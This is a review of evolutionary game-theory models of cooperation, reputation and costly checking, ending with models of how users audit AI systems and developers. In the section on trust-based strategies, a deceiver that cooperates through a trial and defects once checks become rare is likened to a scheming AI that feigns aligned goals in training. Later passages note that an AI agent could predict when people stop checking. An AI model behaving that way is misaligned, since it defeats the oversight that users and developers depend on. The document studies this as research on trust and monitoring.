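Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, varied the mutation rate, which is the chance that a player updating its strategy picks one at random. Their simplest model has 100 players who use ALLD, ALLC or a GTFT that forgives 10% of defections. Relationships are endless, and the cost of cooperating is 70% of the benefit to the other player.

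| Mutation rate | Result |
|---|---|
| 100% | A third of players use each strategy, and 57% of moves are cooperative |
| Somewhat lower | ALLD is the most common strategy |
| About 2.5% to 6% | Most players use GTFT, and about 90% of moves are cooperative |
| 0.4% or less | Virtually everyone uses ALLD virtually all the time |

At a mutation rate of 3%, about three players per generation pick a strategy at random, and on average one of them picks ALLD. That one defector is enough to make the payoffs of GTFT and ALLC differ. Against a defector, an ALLC player loses payoff by cooperating in every round, while a GTFT player does so in only a tenth of them.

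The difference is small when averaged over all partners, but it has a large effect on drift. Suppose one of the 100 players always defects and nobody copies it. With the strength of selection that Tkadlec and colleagues used (β = 10), the chance that ALLC spreads from a single player and replaces GTFT falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000. An occasional defector lowers the GTFT players' payoffs, but it also gives them an advantage over ALLC players because they sometimes defect in return.

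Experimentation also helps populations escape defection. GTFT players do better than ALLD players only once there are more than 27 of them, and experimentation makes that number easier to reach by continually adding new GTFT players.

Too much experimentation harms cooperation. If most players choose strategies at random, the population contains many ALLC players whatever their payoffs, and ALLD earns the most by exploiting them. With a larger set of strategies, in which players can respond to the partner's last move with any probabilities, cooperation falls towards zero as the mutation rate decreases from 100%. It then jumps to nearly its maximum at a rate of about 10%, and declines again when mutations become very rare. The best rate for 100 players is between 1% and 3%.

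To check that ALLC was responsible for the collapse at low rates, Tkadlec and colleagues replaced it with a second copy of ALLD. Cooperation was then high at every sufficiently low mutation rate, even though the new set contained more defectors.

In another version, players kept their strategies but sometimes played a random one for a single relationship. This also protected cooperation, though less strongly than permanent random behaviour did. It gives some support for planting faults deliberately, since someone can stage a defection without becoming a defector.

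### Why the rare-mutation results disagree

The bottom row of the table seems to contradict the three-strategy model of 2005, in which a population with rare mutations could spend nearly all its time playing TFT. The main difference is how hard it is for a population to leave ALLD. Without mistakes, TFT loses to a defector only in the first round, which hardly matters in a long relationship. GTFT loses repeatedly because it continues to forgive the defector.

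The takeover formula from the previous section shows how much this matters. With the payoffs and strength of selection used by Tkadlec and colleagues, a single TFT player who makes no mistakes takes over a population of 100 defectors about 1 time in 8. A single GTFT player who forgives 10% of defections does so about 1 time in 225,000. A single ALLC player takes over a population of either TFT or GTFT players 1 time in 100, and ALLD almost always replaces ALLC. If mutations are very rare, the population therefore spends about 92% of its time at TFT when the conditional strategy is TFT, but more than 99.9% of its time at ALLD when the conditional strategy is GTFT. Van Veelen and García likewise attribute TFT's predominance in the 2005 model to how easily the population returns from ALLD to TFT, which requires a small population and a low complexity cost.

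Experiments can partly settle which mutation rate is realistic. Tkadlec and colleagues cite experiments in which people explored far more often than the rare-mutation assumption allows. If people do explore that often, the calculations in which almost only defectors remain are a poor guide to human groups, though they could better describe a slowly changing population of software agents.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) extended this work to much larger populations and harder games. In a donation game where cooperation cost 95% of the benefit, a population of 1,000 under strong selection spent nearly all its time cooperating at mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%. At rates below 0.01%, it spent more time defecting than cooperating. Cooperation typically ended when drift made reciprocators too lenient.

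Nowak also measured how long each period of cooperation lasted. With 500 or 1,000 players, moderate increases in mutation maintained or lengthened these periods, because a variety of strategies slowed the drift to ALLC. With 100 players, more mutation shortened them. A small population could still benefit from more mutation, but only because it escaped from defection sooner.

This qualifies the 2023 paper's explanation that mutation protects cooperation even among 100 players. Among other differences between the two models, cooperators in Nowak's game gave up more of their own payoff, and each player's payoff came from only a few partners, which adds noise. It seems likely that a trickle of defectors always gives vigilant players some advantage, but that chance can easily outweigh it in a small population.

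### The modeller's choice of strategies

García and Traulsen object that modellers usually pick strategies by hand, and that their choice may predetermine the result. In the set of ALLC, TFT and ALLD, two of the three strategies cooperate with each other, so even choosing among them at random produces a good deal of cooperation. The set also leaves out most strategies no more complicated than TFT. One of these cooperates once and then always defects. Nobody would submit it to a tournament, but under weaker selection it can be about as common as ALLD.

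When García and Traulsen included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, cooperation was modestly but noticeably lower than with the usual three strategies. Under very strong selection, TFT and ALLD were again the most common.

The choice of strategies can also overturn a result. García and Traulsen discuss models of a group project that people may join or stay out of. With four strategies, in which only cooperators can punish and only defectors can be punished, cooperation is common. With 24 strategies, in which anyone can punish anyone, cooperation collapses. With nine strategies, in which people who stay out neither punish nor are punished, it returns. In Nowak's simulations with 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, strategies that remember one round reached full cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma where full cooperation gives the highest joint payoff, provided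 that players could respond with intermediate probabilities. When Nowak allowed only 16 nearly deterministic strategies, they did poorly.

García and Traulsen argue that larger sets are useful even if they include behaviour that nobody observes, because a rare strategy can still provide the path from one state to another. ALLC, for example, can bring about a collapse while hardly ever being common. They don't reject the three-strategy model, but they want modellers to check its results against a complete set of equally complex strategies.

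The objection is a serious but limited challenge to the claim that conditional cooperation drifts into unconditional cooperation. The proof and the automaton simulations, which don't depend on a hand-picked list of strategies, confirm that neutral paths out of cooperation exist and that large populations follow them. But the share of time a population spends cooperating depends heavily on which strategies are included, so the percentages from three-strategy models, including those in the previous section, are better read as comparisons between conditions than as forecasts.

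Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let the payoffs evolve along with the strategies. Cooperation initially gave a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, and mutations could raise both together, adding 1.25 to the benefit for every 1 added to the cost. Players gained from these increases because they raised the payoff from mutual cooperation. But the ratio of benefit to cost kept falling, until few cooperative strategies could resist defectors and cooperation collapsed. It collapsed because the temptation to defect grew, so a collapse in a simulation or a real group isn't by itself evidence that vigilance had already been lost to drift.

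### Neutral invasion in reputation systems

So far, players have responded only to what a partner did to them. In many communities, people also rely on reputation and help those who have treated others well. Reputation could solve the problem, because someone who never sees a defection can still learn about one, but it is open to its own form of neutral invasion.

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) models a population in which one player at a time can give up some of their own payoff to help another. Observers then judge the potential helper as good or bad, based on what that player did and on their own opinion of the recipient. Observers sometimes make errors and may disagree with each other.

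In the extreme case, only one person sees each interaction and nobody gossips, so opinions are statistically independent. Suppose Alice decides whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Alice wants Charlie to approve of her action, but she can't infer his opinion of Bob from her own. To Charlie, Alice seems to help at random, however carefully she distinguishes between good and bad recipients.

Each additional act of help therefore raises Alice's chance of being helped by the same amount. If that gain is worth more than what she gives up by helping, she does best by helping everyone, and if it is worth less, by helping no one. Helping only some recipients is never better than the better of these two options. Murase and Hilbe prove that under these conditions no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable.

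They also show that a population of conditional helpers can't keep out mutants who ignore reputation and help at random, at the population's average rate. Other players can't distinguish the mutants from conditional helpers, so both earn the same, whether the mutants are rare or common. The proof covers populations with at most two strategies, so a mixture of three or more might still keep the mutants out. Once random helpers have taken over, a bad reputation has no consequences, and a defector avoids the cost of helping while still receiving as much help as before.

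This is in one respect worse than the drift from TFT to ALLC, where a few defections are enough to make the vigilant players earn more. Here, paying attention to reputation brings no advantage even though players refuse help and acquire bad reputations all the time.

García and Traulsen describe a related failure in models where everyone sees the same reputations but the norms for judging people can evolve. Players with different norms can behave the same way and earn the same payoff, so the norms drift and cooperation then collapses.

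Murase and Hilbe's result changes when players agree about who is good and who is bad. Their model includes gossip, in which one player adopts another's opinion of a third. The longer players gossip, the more their opinions coincide, and with enough agreement a cooperative norm can be evolutionarily stable. One such norm, Stern Judging, approves of helping good people and refusing to help bad ones. It probably remains stable because errors of judgement always leave a few people with a bad reputation, and players who ignore reputation lose their own good standing by helping them.

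## Models in which checking a partner costs something

In Han and colleagues' model, a player who looks at a partner's move incurs a monitoring cost, ε, in that round. The cost includes the work of establishing whether the move was really cooperative, which may not be obvious from seeing it. For example, a buyer can see that a parcel has arrived but has to examine the contents to know whether they are genuine.

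ALLC players save ε in every round by not checking their partners, so among cooperators they spread by selection and no longer depend on drift. Checking can still be worthwhile if enough partners defect.

### How many defectors make checking pay

Han and colleagues mostly use a donation game in which a cooperator loses 1 and the partner gains 2, so R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0. Relationships last 50 rounds on average, which makes δ = 0.98, and ε is 0.25, a quarter of the payoff from mutual cooperation. All payoffs below are averages per round.

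Suppose that a share d of the population always defects. Against a defector, an ALLC player earns S in every round, while a TFT player earns S in the first round and P in the rest. Retaliation is therefore worth δ(P − S) per round against a defector and nothing against a cooperator. The TFT player pays ε in both cases, so checking every round pays for itself once dδ(P − S) exceeds ε. The break-even share of defectors is

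d* = ε/(δ(P − S))

With the values above, d* is 0.25/0.98, or about 26%. The next table gives the payoffs when a single ALLC player joins a population of TFT players and defectors.

| Share of defectors | ALLC earns | TFT earns | ALLD earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Close to 0% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Defectors earn the least in every row, so their share falls and the population moves down the table. By the time they make up a tenth of the population, ALLC earns 0.15 more than TFT. Successful checking therefore removes the defectors that made it worthwhile. Biologists face the same puzzle with species that reward only their cooperative partners. If selective rewards work, cheats should have disappeared, and the ability to tell partners apart then uses resources without bringing any benefit.

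All three strategies have the same payoff when about 26% of players use ALLD, 23% use ALLC and 51% use TFT. At this mixture, there are just enough defectors to justify checking. Under the replicator equation, small departures from the mixture grow, so the population does not settle there. Without mutation, ALLD eventually takes over, as it does in the three-strategy model whenever TFT carries a cost.

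Classical game theorists have found that rational players can sustain cooperation even when seeing each other's moves lowers their payoffs, for example if they can communicate. Perret and colleagues point out that these results show which equilibria exist but don't show which strategies would spread when players with limited abilities copy each other.

### A trial period followed by occasional checks

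TFT checks its partner in every round, however long the partner has behaved well, and each check reduces TFT's payoff. Han and colleagues' trust-based cooperator, TUC, avoids most of that loss.

1. TUC starts as a TFT player and checks every round.
2. It counts its partner's cooperative moves and subtracts the defections. When the result reaches θ, the trust threshold, TUC begins to trust.
3. From then on it cooperates in every round and checks only with probability p.
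4. If a check reveals a defection, TUC returns to TFT, with a check every round, for the rest of the relationship.

The trust-based defector, TUD, cooperates through the same trial period and then always defects. Perret and colleagues compare it to a scheming AI system, which appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues other goals once they watch it less closely. In this comparison, the monitoring cost corresponds to the cost of auditing the system.

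In the model, TUD has the same θ as TUC, so it knows exactly when its partner relaxes. Han and colleagues describe this as the worst case for TUC. A real deceiver would probably have to use some resources to learn how long its partner stays alert, and a sensible partner would hide that information.

The choice of p involves a trade-off. With a cooperative partner, TUC makes θ + p(r − θ) checks in a relationship of r rounds. With a TUD partner, TUC always loses the first round after the trial. It loses the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on until a check reveals the defection. The expected number of rounds in which TUD exploits TUC is therefore

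(1 − (1 − p)^(r−θ))/p

For 50 rounds and a trial of three, the two checking rates that Perret and colleagues compare give the following results.

| | p = 0.25 | p = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on a cooperative partner | 14.75 | 4.9 |
| Checking cost per round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Rounds in which TUD exploits TUC | 4 | 21 |
| TUC earns against TUC | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| TUD earns against TUC | 0.21 | 0.90 |
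| Share of TUD above which it earns more than TUC | 71% | 12% |

TFT's checking cost would be 0.25 per round, so even the more careful version of TUC saves about 70% of it. Checking less often than that saves only another 0.05 per round but exposes TUC to five times as much exploitation. At p = 0.04, a lone TUD player still earns slightly less than the TUC players around it. Below about p = 0.035, or one check in 29 rounds, the TUD player earns more, and deception can spread from a single player.

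TUC is also rather wasteful in this model after it discovers a deception. At p = 0.25, TUC loses 4 in total over TUD's four exploitative rounds, then loses another 10.75 by checking a known defector in the remaining 43 rounds. A strategy called grim, which defects permanently after the first defection it sees, could stop checking at that point. Han and colleagues list grim among the important strategies they left out.

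### Which strategy prevails

Han and colleagues let all five strategies compete in a population of 100 with very rare mutations and varied the conditions. The most common strategies were as follows.

| Conditions | Most common |
|---|---|
| No checking cost | TUC and TFT |
| Checking cost up to about 0.3 | TUC |
| High checking cost | ALLD |
| TUC checks too rarely, low cost | TFT |
| TUC checks too rarely, intermediate cost | TUD |
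| TUC checks too rarely, high cost | ALLD |
| 20 rounds, stakes one tenth as high | ALLD |
| 20 rounds, medium stakes | TUC |
| 20 rounds, stakes 1,000 times as high | TUD |
| High stakes, sufficiently long relationships | TUC |

With the standard values, the takeover formula gives long-run shares of time of about 40% for TUC, 27% for ALLD, 17% for TUD, 12% for TFT and 5% for ALLC. Without TUC and TUD, the population spends about 67% of its time at ALLD. Adding the two trust-based strategies thus raises the time spent at cooperative strategies from about 33% to 57%, even though TUD is a deceiver.

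The share of cooperative strategies doesn't explain this improvement. It falls from two of three in the original set to three of five in the larger one, so players choosing at random would cooperate slightly less with the larger set. Han and colleagues also found similar patterns with trial periods of 5 and 10 rounds.

Trust-based strategies reduce cooperation in one case, when the cost of checking is low but TUC still checks very rarely. TUD then exploits TUC and becomes more common, whereas TFT alone would have checked often enough to prevent this. Reduced checking is therefore useful only when the cost of checking is high enough to be worth avoiding.

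Han and colleagues varied the stakes by multiplying all the game's payoffs while leaving the checking cost unchanged. At a tenth of the usual stakes, mutual cooperation yields 0.1 per round. Checking costs TFT more than that, and it costs TUC an average of about 0.09 per round in a 20-round relationship, which leaves hardly any benefit.

The result for very high stakes and short relationships is harder to explain. Han and colleagues attribute TUD's success to the huge gain from defecting against a trusting partner, which a short relationship leaves little chance to offset. But by their formulas, a lone TUD player among TUC players who check a quarter of the time earns only about 55% of what the TUC players earn from each other, even at 1,000 times the usual stakes, so TUD does not win by outperforming them.

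The weak point is probably ALLC. Its advantage over TUC is the saved checking cost, which doesn't depend on the stakes, so it still takes over from TUC about 1 time in 66. Either type of defector then replaces ALLC almost immediately. To return, conditional cooperators would have to survive initial losses that are now 1,000 times as large. Larger payoff differences also make players almost always copy the more successful strategy, so chance can hardly ever bring cooperation back. Because the result depends partly on how the model links stakes to copying, it is a poor guide to whether someone would trust a chatbot with a multi-million-dollar transaction. Even outside the model, though, a short relationship leaves little time to recover a large early loss.

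### Rare but influential unconditional cooperators

In the prisoner's dilemma, Perret and colleagues find that trust-based strategies are very common while ALLC is almost absent. This is good evidence against the view that conditional trust inevitably becomes unconditional trust. A strategy that checks only occasionally avoids most of the checking cost and can compete with one that never checks, even when the population includes deceivers.

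However, ALLC can cause collapses even when rare, as it does in the three-strategy model. Under Han and colleagues' standard values, a single ALLC player takes over a TUC population about 1 time in 71. This is less often than the 1 in 37 for a TFT population, but far more often than the 1 in 770 for TUD or 1 in 1,600 for ALLD. Once ALLC has taken over, a single ALLD player replaces it about 1 time in 10, and a single TUD player about 1 time in 11.

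ALLC populations therefore don't last long, and nearly nine in ten shifts from cooperation to defection start from them. TUC makes shifts from ALLC to defection less frequent but doesn't eliminate them.

### Games with less to gain from defecting

Perret and colleagues extended the model to two other games, keeping R = 1 and P = 0 and varying T and S. In snowdrift, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would like the other to clear it but would rather clear it alone than stay stuck. In stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together. Each does best by cooperating if the other does, but gets nothing for the effort if the other goes after a hare.

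| Game | Payoffs | A lone defector among ALLC players | ALLC in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > 1 > 0 > S | Gains | Almost absent |
| Snowdrift | T > 1 > S > 0 | Gains | Common |
| Stag hunt | 1 > T > 0 > S | Loses | Common |

TUC is common in all three, and ALLC is also common in the last two, partly because of the payoffs. In stag hunt, a defector who joins a population of unconditional cooperators earns less than they do, so defectors gain no advantage when players stop checking. Conditional strategies still help to start cooperation, but ALLC players can then take over and save the cost of checking. Perret and colleagues call reciprocity a springboard in this game.

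In snowdrift, a defector gains among ALLC players, but the ALLC players still get something from the encounter. S is greater than P, so a player who retaliates gives up S and receives only P. The break-even formula then has no positive solution, so TFT can't earn more than ALLC at any share of defectors. Defectors can't take over completely, because a lone cooperator among them earns more than they earn from each other.

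A checking cost of 0.25 makes TFT close to absent in many stag hunts, but overall cooperation falls less there than in the prisoner's dilemma because most of it comes from ALLC. Adding TUC and TUD raises cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect is high. Perret and colleagues suggest that lowering the checking cost should also help most in the prisoner's dilemma. The danger of unconditional trust therefore depends heavily on the partner's incentives. A user may lose little by checking an AI agent less often if the agent's developer shares the user's interests, but could lose a lot if the agent earns commission on unnecessary warranties.

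### How mistakes affect trust

Checking less often also helps when players occasionally make the wrong move, because TUC overlooks any mistake made in a round it doesn't check, whereas TFT retaliates against every mistake.

If a cooperative partner makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, TFT has a 38% chance of seeing at least one mistake in the 47 rounds after the trial period. TUC's chance is 11% at p = 0.25 and 2% at p = 0.04.

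In Perret and colleagues' simulations, more mistakes made TUC less common and ALLD more common, but TUC still held a considerable share when players made the wrong move 5% of the time. In all three games, error rates of up to 10% preserved or increased the benefit of trust-based strategies for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this benefit was largest at error rates of 2% to 3%. In stag hunt, trust-based strategies raised cooperation only when mistakes were possible.

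Lowering p from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in snowdrift and stag hunt but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma. This fits the trade-off in the table for TUC and TUD. When a deceiver has much to gain, the extra exposure to deception outweighs the benefits of checking less often and forgiving mistakes.

However, TFT is a weak competitor when players make mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat also forgives mistakes, but neither Han and colleagues nor Perret and colleagues included it. It could also check less often, since a player who has already decided to forgive whatever happened in a round has no reason to look. Some of TUC's advantage under mistakes might therefore disappear if the models included more strategies.

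### When players can change how often they check

Perret and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed θ and p in advance. Fixing p limits what the model can show about whether vigilance lasts, because a gradual loss of vigilance would be a fall in p, the rate at which TUC players check their partners. In a population of TUC players, one who checks 20% of the time instead of 25% earns about 0.012 more per round, and one who checks 15% of the time earns still more. The optimal checking rate that Han and colleagues found applies when all TUC players use the same p, so an individual player may not want to keep to it.

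The payoffs show how often a trusting player should check its partner to serve its own interests. Suppose some partners who pass the trial are TUD players and the rest are honest.

| Share of TUD among partners who pass the trial | Checking rate that earns the most |
|---|---|
| Below 1.4% | Never |
| 5% | About 5% of rounds |
| 10% | About 8% of rounds |
| About half | 25% of rounds |

Some checking is worthwhile once deceivers make up 1.4% of the population, far below the 26% that TFT needs. Checking lowers TFT's payoff in every round, while an occasional check lowers it only slightly and can prevent dozens of rounds of exploitation, so rare checks can survive in a much more honest population than constant checks can. But the paradox remains, because the best checking rate falls to zero if deceivers become rarer than 1.4%. At that rate, a player who puts partners through a trial never checks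 them again and so cooperates unconditionally from the fourth round on.

TUD would start to gain long before that, once p fell below about 3.5%, and its return would make checking worthwhile again. The population might settle at a low rate of checking or go through repeated waves of deception. We can't determine which from the model, and Perret and colleagues leave the evolution of θ and p to future work.

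They also assumed that a partner can never regain lost trust. Letting trust return could bring more cooperation in the long run, but it would give deceivers another chance. Perret and colleagues argue that deceivers might not succeed, because they would have to cooperate for a long time before they could defect again.

That argument looks weak in the donation game. A deceiver that exploits TUC for four rounds gains 1 more per round than an honest player. If it then cooperates while TUC retaliates once, it loses 2, and for the rest of the new trial it earns the same as an honest partner. Leaving checking costs aside, it comes out 2 ahead each time, and a longer trial only makes these gains less frequent.

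Without the threat of losing the whole remaining relationship, a deceiver could profit from repeated deception unless TUC checked more than half of all rounds. The same limit applies to generous tit-for-tat with these payoffs. In the model, the deceiver does lose the remaining relationship, so TUC needs far fewer checks. Someone who gives a dishonest partner a fresh start after each apology doesn't have that protection, unless cooperation stops for long enough that the partner loses more than the deception earned.

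Both models also assume a single population whose members have the same abilities and copy one another. But customers don't copy the strategies of sales agents, and an AI agent could check with less effort than a person or predict when the person will stop checking. For this reason, Perret and colleagues propose modelling AI agents as a separate population, and models of users and developers already treat those two groups as separate populations.

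Some experimental evidence supports the prediction that people check less as trust builds up. In a trust game that Perret and colleagues cite, players sought less information about their partners when it cost something, and sought less in later rounds.

### Lasting differences among partners

The paradox depends on defectors disappearing once they stop doing well, but some partners fail to cooperate for reasons unrelated to strategy, and retaliation can't remove them. *Evolution of cooperation between individuals* (Lotem, Fishman and Stone, 1999) simulated reputation-based help among players that included individuals in too poor a condition to help anyone, such as the sick or the very young. Players who helped everyone wasted help on partners who could never return it, which gave an advantage to players who helped selectively.

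According to the break-even formula, with a checking cost of ε = 0.25, such partners would have to make up 26% of the population for TFT to match ALLC. TUC with p = 0.25 would need about 9%, because it checks honest partners less often. If ε were only 0.01, about 1% would be enough for TFT. A small but permanent share of unreliable partners can therefore sustain checking only if ε is low. It also sustains checking mainly during the trial period, because partners who never cooperate don't get past it and so give TUC no reason to keep checking those who do.

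McNamara, Stephens and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, studied a population in which variation in trustworthiness can sustain itself. One player decides whether to trust another. If the first player declines, both earn a small payoff s. If the first player trusts the second, both earn a larger payoff r when the second cooperates, but when the second defects, it earns 1 and the first earns nothing. Second players differ in trustworthiness, their probability of cooperating. First players can trust everyone, trust no one, or give up c of their payoff to see several of a partner's past decisions before choosing.

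A simplified case shows why variation among partners matters more than the number of defectors. Suppose that a share u of partners always defects, the rest always cooperate, and checking reveals a partner's type but reduces the player's payoff by c. Checking beats trusting everyone if u × s exceeds c, and beats trusting no one if (1 − u)(r − s) exceeds c. With s = 0.56, r = 0.77 and c = 0.04, values from one of McNamara and colleagues' examples, checking is the best option when between about 7% and 81% of partners are untrustworthy. Outside that range, a player can predict its partner well enough without checking.

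When nobody could observe past decisions, trustworthiness and trust both fell towards zero in the model. When players could give up some payoff to see one of a partner's past decisions, the outcome depended on how often trustworthiness mutated. At mutation rates of 0.001 and 0.01, partners were too similar for checking to be worth the lost payoff. At a rate of 0.1, partners differed enough for checking to be worthwhile, and the players who checked made the population more trustworthy.

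When players can see two of a partner's past decisions, variation in trustworthiness could persist for another reason. Against players who trust everyone, a partner earns the most by always defecting. Against players who check, a partner does best by cooperating often enough to pass the check and defecting the rest of the time. With the right mix of both kinds of player, these two strategies earn the same, and partners split into a group that always defects and a group that is fairly trustworthy. This split keeps checking worthwhile, and checking keeps the fairly trustworthy group from dying out. McNamara and colleagues deliberately set a low rate for mutations that produce checkers, so checkers survived because they did well, not because mutation kept replacing them.

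This mixture was stable for some values. For others the population cycled, and cycling became more common as players could see more past decisions. When most partners were trustworthy, players who trusted everyone multiplied, which favoured less trustworthy partners. Players who trusted no one then spread, and trustworthiness eventually recovered. The cycle resembles the one from TFT to ALLC to ALLD and back, except that here the players who check their partners never die out.

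Even in the stable case, checking survives because some players keep falling victim to partners who always defect. Checking requires players to see what a partner did to others, so a partner who behaves well with everyone until a chosen moment, as TUD does with each TUC player, would pass the check.

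## Models of AI users and AI developers

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) modelled AI users and the companies that develop AI as separate populations. Members of each population copy its most successful members. As in the models of Han and colleagues, trust means checking less often.

### Five kinds of users and two kinds of developers

A user and a developer interact for r rounds, ten in the examples. The developer is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. The user follows one of five strategies:

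- AllA always adopts the AI and never checks it, like ALLC.
- AllN never adopts it.
- TFT adopts in the first round, checks in every round, and continues to adopt only if the last round was safe.
- TUA is the counterpart of TUC. It starts as TFT, but after three safe rounds in a row it always adopts and checks only a quarter of the time.
- DtG is the reverse of TUA. It starts as TFT, but after three unsafe rounds in a row it stops adopting and checks only a quarter of the time.

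A user gains 4 from a round with safe AI and 4μ from a round with unsafe AI. Bashir and colleagues mostly set μ to −0.2, so the user loses 0.8 per round with unsafe AI. Each check costs ε. A developer gains 4 whenever a user adopts its product. Safe development costs c = 0.5 per round, even if nobody adopts, while an unsafe developer pays a penalty v for each round of adoption. With ε = 0.5 and v = 0.1, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

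| User's strategy | User earns with safe AI | User earns with unsafe AI | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllA | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| TUA | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| TFT | 3.50 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| DtG | 3.50 | −0.32 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| AllN | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

Users who follow any of the three checking strategies abandon an unsafe developer after one round, so the developer earns a tenth of what it would earn from an AllA user. TUA does at least as well as TFT against both kinds of developer.

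### Three long-run outcomes

Bashir and colleagues find three outcomes that can be stable when each population is infinitely large and follows the replicator equation. Which one is stable depends on whether unsafe AI harms users and whether the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

| | Penalty below safety cost (v < c) | Penalty above safety cost (v > c) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe AI harms users (μ < 0) | Nobody adopts, and developers are unsafe | Either nobody adopts and developers are unsafe, or everyone adopts safe AI |
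| Unsafe AI still benefits users (μ > 0) | Everyone adopts unsafe AI | Everyone adopts safe AI |

When everyone adopts safe AI without checking, a developer that becomes unsafe saves c but incurs the penalty v. Unconditional adoption of safe AI is therefore stable only if v is greater than c. The monitoring cost doesn't appear in any of these conditions. If the penalty is high enough, developers still have a reason to be safe even when users stop checking altogether.

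The sanction then deters unsafe development as users' vigilance did before, but only because the model deducts v from every unsafe developer whose product is in use, whether or not the user checks. In practice, someone has to discover the violation. If inspectors caught one unsafe product in ten, the fine would have to exceed 5, more than a developer earns from an adoption, to outweigh a safety cost of 0.5. If violations came to light only through users' own checks, the penalty would disappear once users stopped checking, and unconditional adoption would be unstable again.

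Checking also matters when the penalty is high but unsafe AI harms users, because there are then two stable outcomes, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. When v = 1 and users can only be AllA or AllN, developers become safe only if more than half of users adopt. A user who checks influences developers much more than an AllA user, because an unsafe developer earns 3.2 less than a safe one from a user who checks, but only 0.5 less from an AllA user. Checking can therefore help a population reach safe development, even if sanctions maintain it afterwards.

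Bashir and colleagues also studied finite populations of 100 users and 100 developers with rare mutations. TUA and DtG became dominant at monitoring costs up to about 0.2, and AllA became dominant when the penalty was 1. Making TUA and DtG available raised adoption at every monitoring cost. This isn't necessarily good for users, since adoption includes the use of unsafe AI.

### What happens as checking becomes more expensive

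The replicator simulations started with equal shares of all strategies and used a penalty of 0.1, well below the safety cost of 0.5. When the monitoring cost was low, developers quickly became safe. At a monitoring cost of 0.5, both populations cycled. AllA was often the most common strategy, and developers exploited it by becoming unsafe. More vigilant user strategies then spread until developers became safe again. At a monitoring cost of 1, AllA spread first, developers became unsafe, and users then permanently stopped adopting.

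The payoffs explain most of this. The next table shows which kind of strategy earns a user the most, depending on the share of unsafe developers.

| Monitoring cost | Adopting without checking is best | Checking is best | Refusing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 7% unsafe | 7% to 97% | Above 97% |
| 0.5 | Below 51% | 51% to 92% | Above 92% |
| 1 | Below 80% | 80% to 84% | Above 84% |

Developers, for their part, respond to the share of users who check. If nobody refuses to adopt, safe development earns more once that share exceeds

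k* = (c − v)/((b − v)(1 − 1/r))

where b is the 4 that a developer gains from an adoption. With the values in the simulations, k* is about 11%. A safe developer earns 0.4 less than an unsafe one from each AllA user but 3.11 more from each user who checks, so one vigilant user outweighs almost eight who aren't.

At a monitoring cost of 0.5, users and developers are in balance when about 89% of users are AllA, 11% are DtG and 51% of developers are unsafe. Populations near this mixture circle around it without settling. At a cost of 1, the balance point has 80% unsafe developers. If the cost rises slightly further, users do best to refuse, and developers then have no reason to pay for safety.

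Bashir and colleagues exclude mixtures of AllA and checking users from their list of three equilibria, but their reason holds only when unsafe AI still benefits users. They instead link the simulated cycles to a mixture of AllA and AllN, which by their own conditions can't exist when the penalty is below the safety cost. The cycles are plausible, but the excluded mixture of AllA and checking users explains them best.

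The safe outcome at low checking cost also cannot be permanent if checking costs anything, because AllA users then multiply until fewer than 11% of users check. The paper also reports that DtG became the most common strategy in this simulation. That is hard to reconcile with the payoffs, since TUA earns more than DtG whenever most developers are safe.

Bashir and colleagues' results show that a penalty above the cost of safety can keep developers acting safely however much monitoring costs, and that low-cost monitoring can make developers act safely, at least for a time, even when the penalty is far too low. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that low-cost monitoring and strong penalties are both necessary.

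### Users and developers that learn from experience

In another version, users and developers learn from their own payoffs through Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, instead of copying each other. Each agent keeps an estimate of what every strategy earns. After each game, it moves the estimate for the strategy it used a fraction of the way towards the payoff it just received. This fraction is called the learning rate. It usually picks the strategy with the highest estimate, but with a small probability, the exploration rate, it picks one at random.

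Bashir and colleagues simulated 100 users and 100 developers, paired at random in each episode, and averaged the results over 50 simulations. The penalty was again 0.1, the learning rate was 0.05, and the exploration rate was 0.01.

When the monitoring cost was 0, developers became safe, and users divided about evenly among TFT, TUA and DtG, with fewer at AllA. As the cost rose to 1, more users learned to adopt without checking, but enough stayed with TUA to keep most developers safe. At 1.5, TUA became rarer, more developers were unsafe and more users refused to adopt. At 2, TFT and TUA soon died out, leaving developers unsafe and users not adopting.

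Safe development survived at higher monitoring costs here than in the replicator simulations because a minority of checking users could persist.

Exploration made the minority less likely to die out. With an exploration rate of 0.1, 56% of developers were still safe at a monitoring cost of 2, although most users were AllA. Raising the learning rate to 0.2 had the opposite effect. At a monitoring cost of 1.5, every developer was unsafe and no users adopted. When the exploration rate was also cut to 0.001, all developers were unsafe at a cost of 1. Fast learners switched to AllA so quickly that TUA and DtG died out.

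Three of the five strategies involve checking, so at an exploration rate of 0.1, random choice alone makes about 6% of users check at any time, roughly half of the 11% that developers respond to. The rest presumably check because their estimates are wrong or out of date, since no checking strategy ever earns more than AllA above a monitoring cost of about 1.5. At a cost of 2, safe development therefore depends on users who would do better not to check. Tkadlec and colleagues found a similar benefit from experimentation in the prisoner's dilemma.

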